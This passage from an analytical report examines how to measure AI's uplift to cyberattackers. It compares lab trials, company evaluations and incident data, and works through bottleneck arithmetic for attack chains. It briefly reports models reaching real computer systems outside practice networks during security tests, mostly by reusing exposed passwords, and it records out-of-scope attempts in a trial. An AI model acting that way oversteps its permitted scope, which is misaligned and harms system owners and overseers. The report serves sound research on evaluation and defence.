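| Baseline | People assigned to work without AI | None, or an estimate of experts' time | Other attackers, who may differ in many ways |
| Realism | A practice network, for a few hours | A practice network or real products | Real victims |
| Motives and skill | Volunteers whose skill researchers can assess | Researchers who want the model to succeed | Criminals and spies whose skill investigators must infer |
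| Live defenders | Usually none | Usually none | Present, but of uneven quality |
| Age of the models | Often months old | Often the newest | A mixture, including cheap and old ones |
| Speed of results | Months | Days or weeks | Weeks for warnings, often more than a year for counts |
| Success | Completing a set task or finding flaws | Completing a set task | A break-in that somebody noticed and reported |

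A trial's great advantage is its comparison group, which works without AI, but that condition is becoming artificial. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 95% had used AI tools for it in the previous year. Someone who has relied on AI for a year and must suddenly do without it may perform worse than if they had never started, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. If people in the comparison group use AI anyway, it will look less helpful than it is. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected this kind of cheating to be much more common than cheating in drug trials, because participants can easily get hold of AI. Yu and colleagues recorded everyone's screens, which makes cheating harder.

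Volunteers in laboratory studies attack the network they are given, whereas a criminal who meets a difficult target can move on to an easier one. AI may therefore increase the number of victims without making any particular network easier to enter. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also worried about how well students and professionals can stand in for criminals. One, who was working on a cybersecurity study, said of artificial tasks, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

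Of the ways laboratory studies differ from real attacks, the lack of defenders probably exaggerates AI's help the most. AISI says its test networks have no active defenders and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. In Yu and colleagues' trial, participants with AI made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, while those without it made 8. On a monitored network, any of these attempts could alert a defender. If each had a 2% chance of doing so, the typical participant with AI, who made five or six, would have about a 10% chance of being detected. The four who made the most, at least 85 each, would each have a chance of more than 80%. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and fight attacks.

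Trial results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long an expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have more than tripled between the start of RAND's trial in September 2025 and its publication in late May 2026. Sperisen and colleagues published the far stronger results for Claude Code four weeks later.

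Martin reported that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These accidents show that models can exploit familiar weaknesses outside a practice network, but the companies weren't trying to measure how often they do so.

### Choosing tests from real attacks

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to connect laboratory studies with incident data. They turned their misuse records and breach investigations into seven typical attack chains, such as phishing and ransomware. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that took attackers the most time, skill or effort, partly by asking experts to estimate how much of these each stage took in past attacks compared with the others. Finally, they tested a model on tasks from those stages.

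Rodriguez and colleagues proposed tracking the cost of a basket of attacks as AI improves, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. A model lowers that cost a lot if it makes an expensive stage of an attack cheap, but barely changes it by speeding up a stage that was already cheap.

In the first results, now dated, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 1 of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mostly offered attackers speed and scale. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected stages where AI showed promise, such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection.

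The method chooses tests from past attacks, so it misses any approach that was too expensive for attackers to try. A cheap and capable model could make such an approach practical.

### Why laboratory gains can disappear outside

Bottlenecks explain how a large gain in the laboratory can have almost no effect on real attacks. Suppose an attacker must get in, explore the network, spread to an important machine and steal data, and the chances of completing these steps are 40%, 90%, 5% and 80%. All four succeed in 1.4% of attempts. If AI raises the chance of exploring successfully from 90% to 100%, the overall success rate rises only to 1.6%, whereas raising the chance of spreading from 5% to 10% doubles it to 2.9%.

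Helping with one step multiplies the attack's total chance of success by the ratio of that step's new chance to its old one. Improving a step that already works 90% of the time can raise the total by at most 11%, while improving one that works 5% of the time could raise it as much as twentyfold. When a step is practically impossible, help with the earlier ones achieves nothing, which is roughly what happened to the beginners on RAND's harder chains.

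Skilled attackers are more often limited by time. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours, 5 of them spent writing malware and 60 exploring the network. AI that writes malware ten times as fast saves 4.5 hours, while AI that cuts exploration time by a quarter saves 15. A trial that tested malware writing would show a tenfold speedup, but the attacker could carry out only about 5% more intrusions a year.

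In biology, AI's help with planning may not have carried over to laboratory work. AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as people with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But when 153 novices did related laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of those with AI finished (probably four people), compared with 6.6% of those with the internet (probably five). AISI has also seen novices succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, so practical skill may not always be the limit.

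Results from AI companies' own biology trials also vary. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. It also lists a controlled trial with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The ratios come without significance tests, so they may partly reflect chance.

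A trial can also understate uplift if it measures whether attackers can complete a task when what they lack is labour. The operators of GTG-1002 could probably have carried out most steps of their espionage campaign themselves, so a trial that measured whether AI helped them complete each step might have found no uplift. Yet Anthropic's Jacob Klein estimated that AI saved them the labour of about ten people.

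Some limits on attackers are not part of any hacking test. A ransomware gang, for example, still has to persuade the victim to pay and then has to launder the money. As AI removes one limit, another becomes the main constraint, so a stage of an attack that mattered little in 2025 might determine how much harm attackers do in 2027.

### Using each to check the other

Researchers can use laboratory results to predict which techniques should spread among less skilled attackers, then check the predictions against incident data. They would first measure how much AI helps novices with each technique and find out how often unskilled attackers used it before AI. Unskilled attackers should use a technique more often if AI helps novices a lot with it and they seldom used it before. Their use should stay about the same if AI doesn't help novices with the technique or if they already used it routinely.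 Researchers would have to write down these predictions before checking them.

For example, people with AI were 4.3 times as likely to reach the internal network in Yu and colleagues' trial (65% compared with 15%). Suppose 2% of unskilled attackers' intrusions got that far before AI, and a quarter of these attackers now use it. If the laboratory gain carried over fully to real attacks, the share would rise to about 3.7%. If the share stayed at 2%, something outside the laboratory, such as live defenders, would probably be cancelling the gain. To tell 2% from 3.7% reliably, researchers would need around 1,500 intrusions from before AI and another 1,500 from after. They would also need a way to judge skill that doesn't depend on how far the attacker got.

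The trial also suggests that attackers who rely on the same AI model may break in by similar routes. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network, 12 first got in through the same web application. Two people without AI got in through a network gateway, where nobody with AI succeeded. If this pattern holds in real attacks, intrusions by attackers using the same model should resemble each other more than those of other attackers do. Analysts can test this with technique lists, since they only have to compare how much the lists overlap.

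Laboratory results can also be used to predict when attackers will catch up. AISI estimates that the best open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", so comparable open models would be due between August and November. Martin reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. That fits the prediction, but one match is weak evidence, especially since attack frameworks such as ARTEX were spreading in the same months. A better test will come with GPT-6 Astra, which AISI was testing by late September. Open models with similar abilities should appear between about late January and late April 2027.

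Researchers can also use incident data to correct the experiments. The data show which tools attackers use. Four in five of the banned accounts in Anthropic's records had misused a coding agent, while RAND tested chatbots. The data also show where attacks fail or stall, which would help researchers choose tasks that really limit attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on these bottlenecks, and want security teams and AI companies to build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity.

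Trials could help investigators decide which real attacks used AI. Yu and colleagues know which of their 40 participants had AI, and all 40 attacked identical networks. If experts tried to identify the AI-assisted attacks using only the traces left on those networks, researchers could count how often they missed AI and how often they wrongly reported it. Analysts could use those two error rates to correct comparisons of real attacks with and without AI. The rates would probably be too low for real attacks, since paid volunteers have no reason to hide their use of AI.
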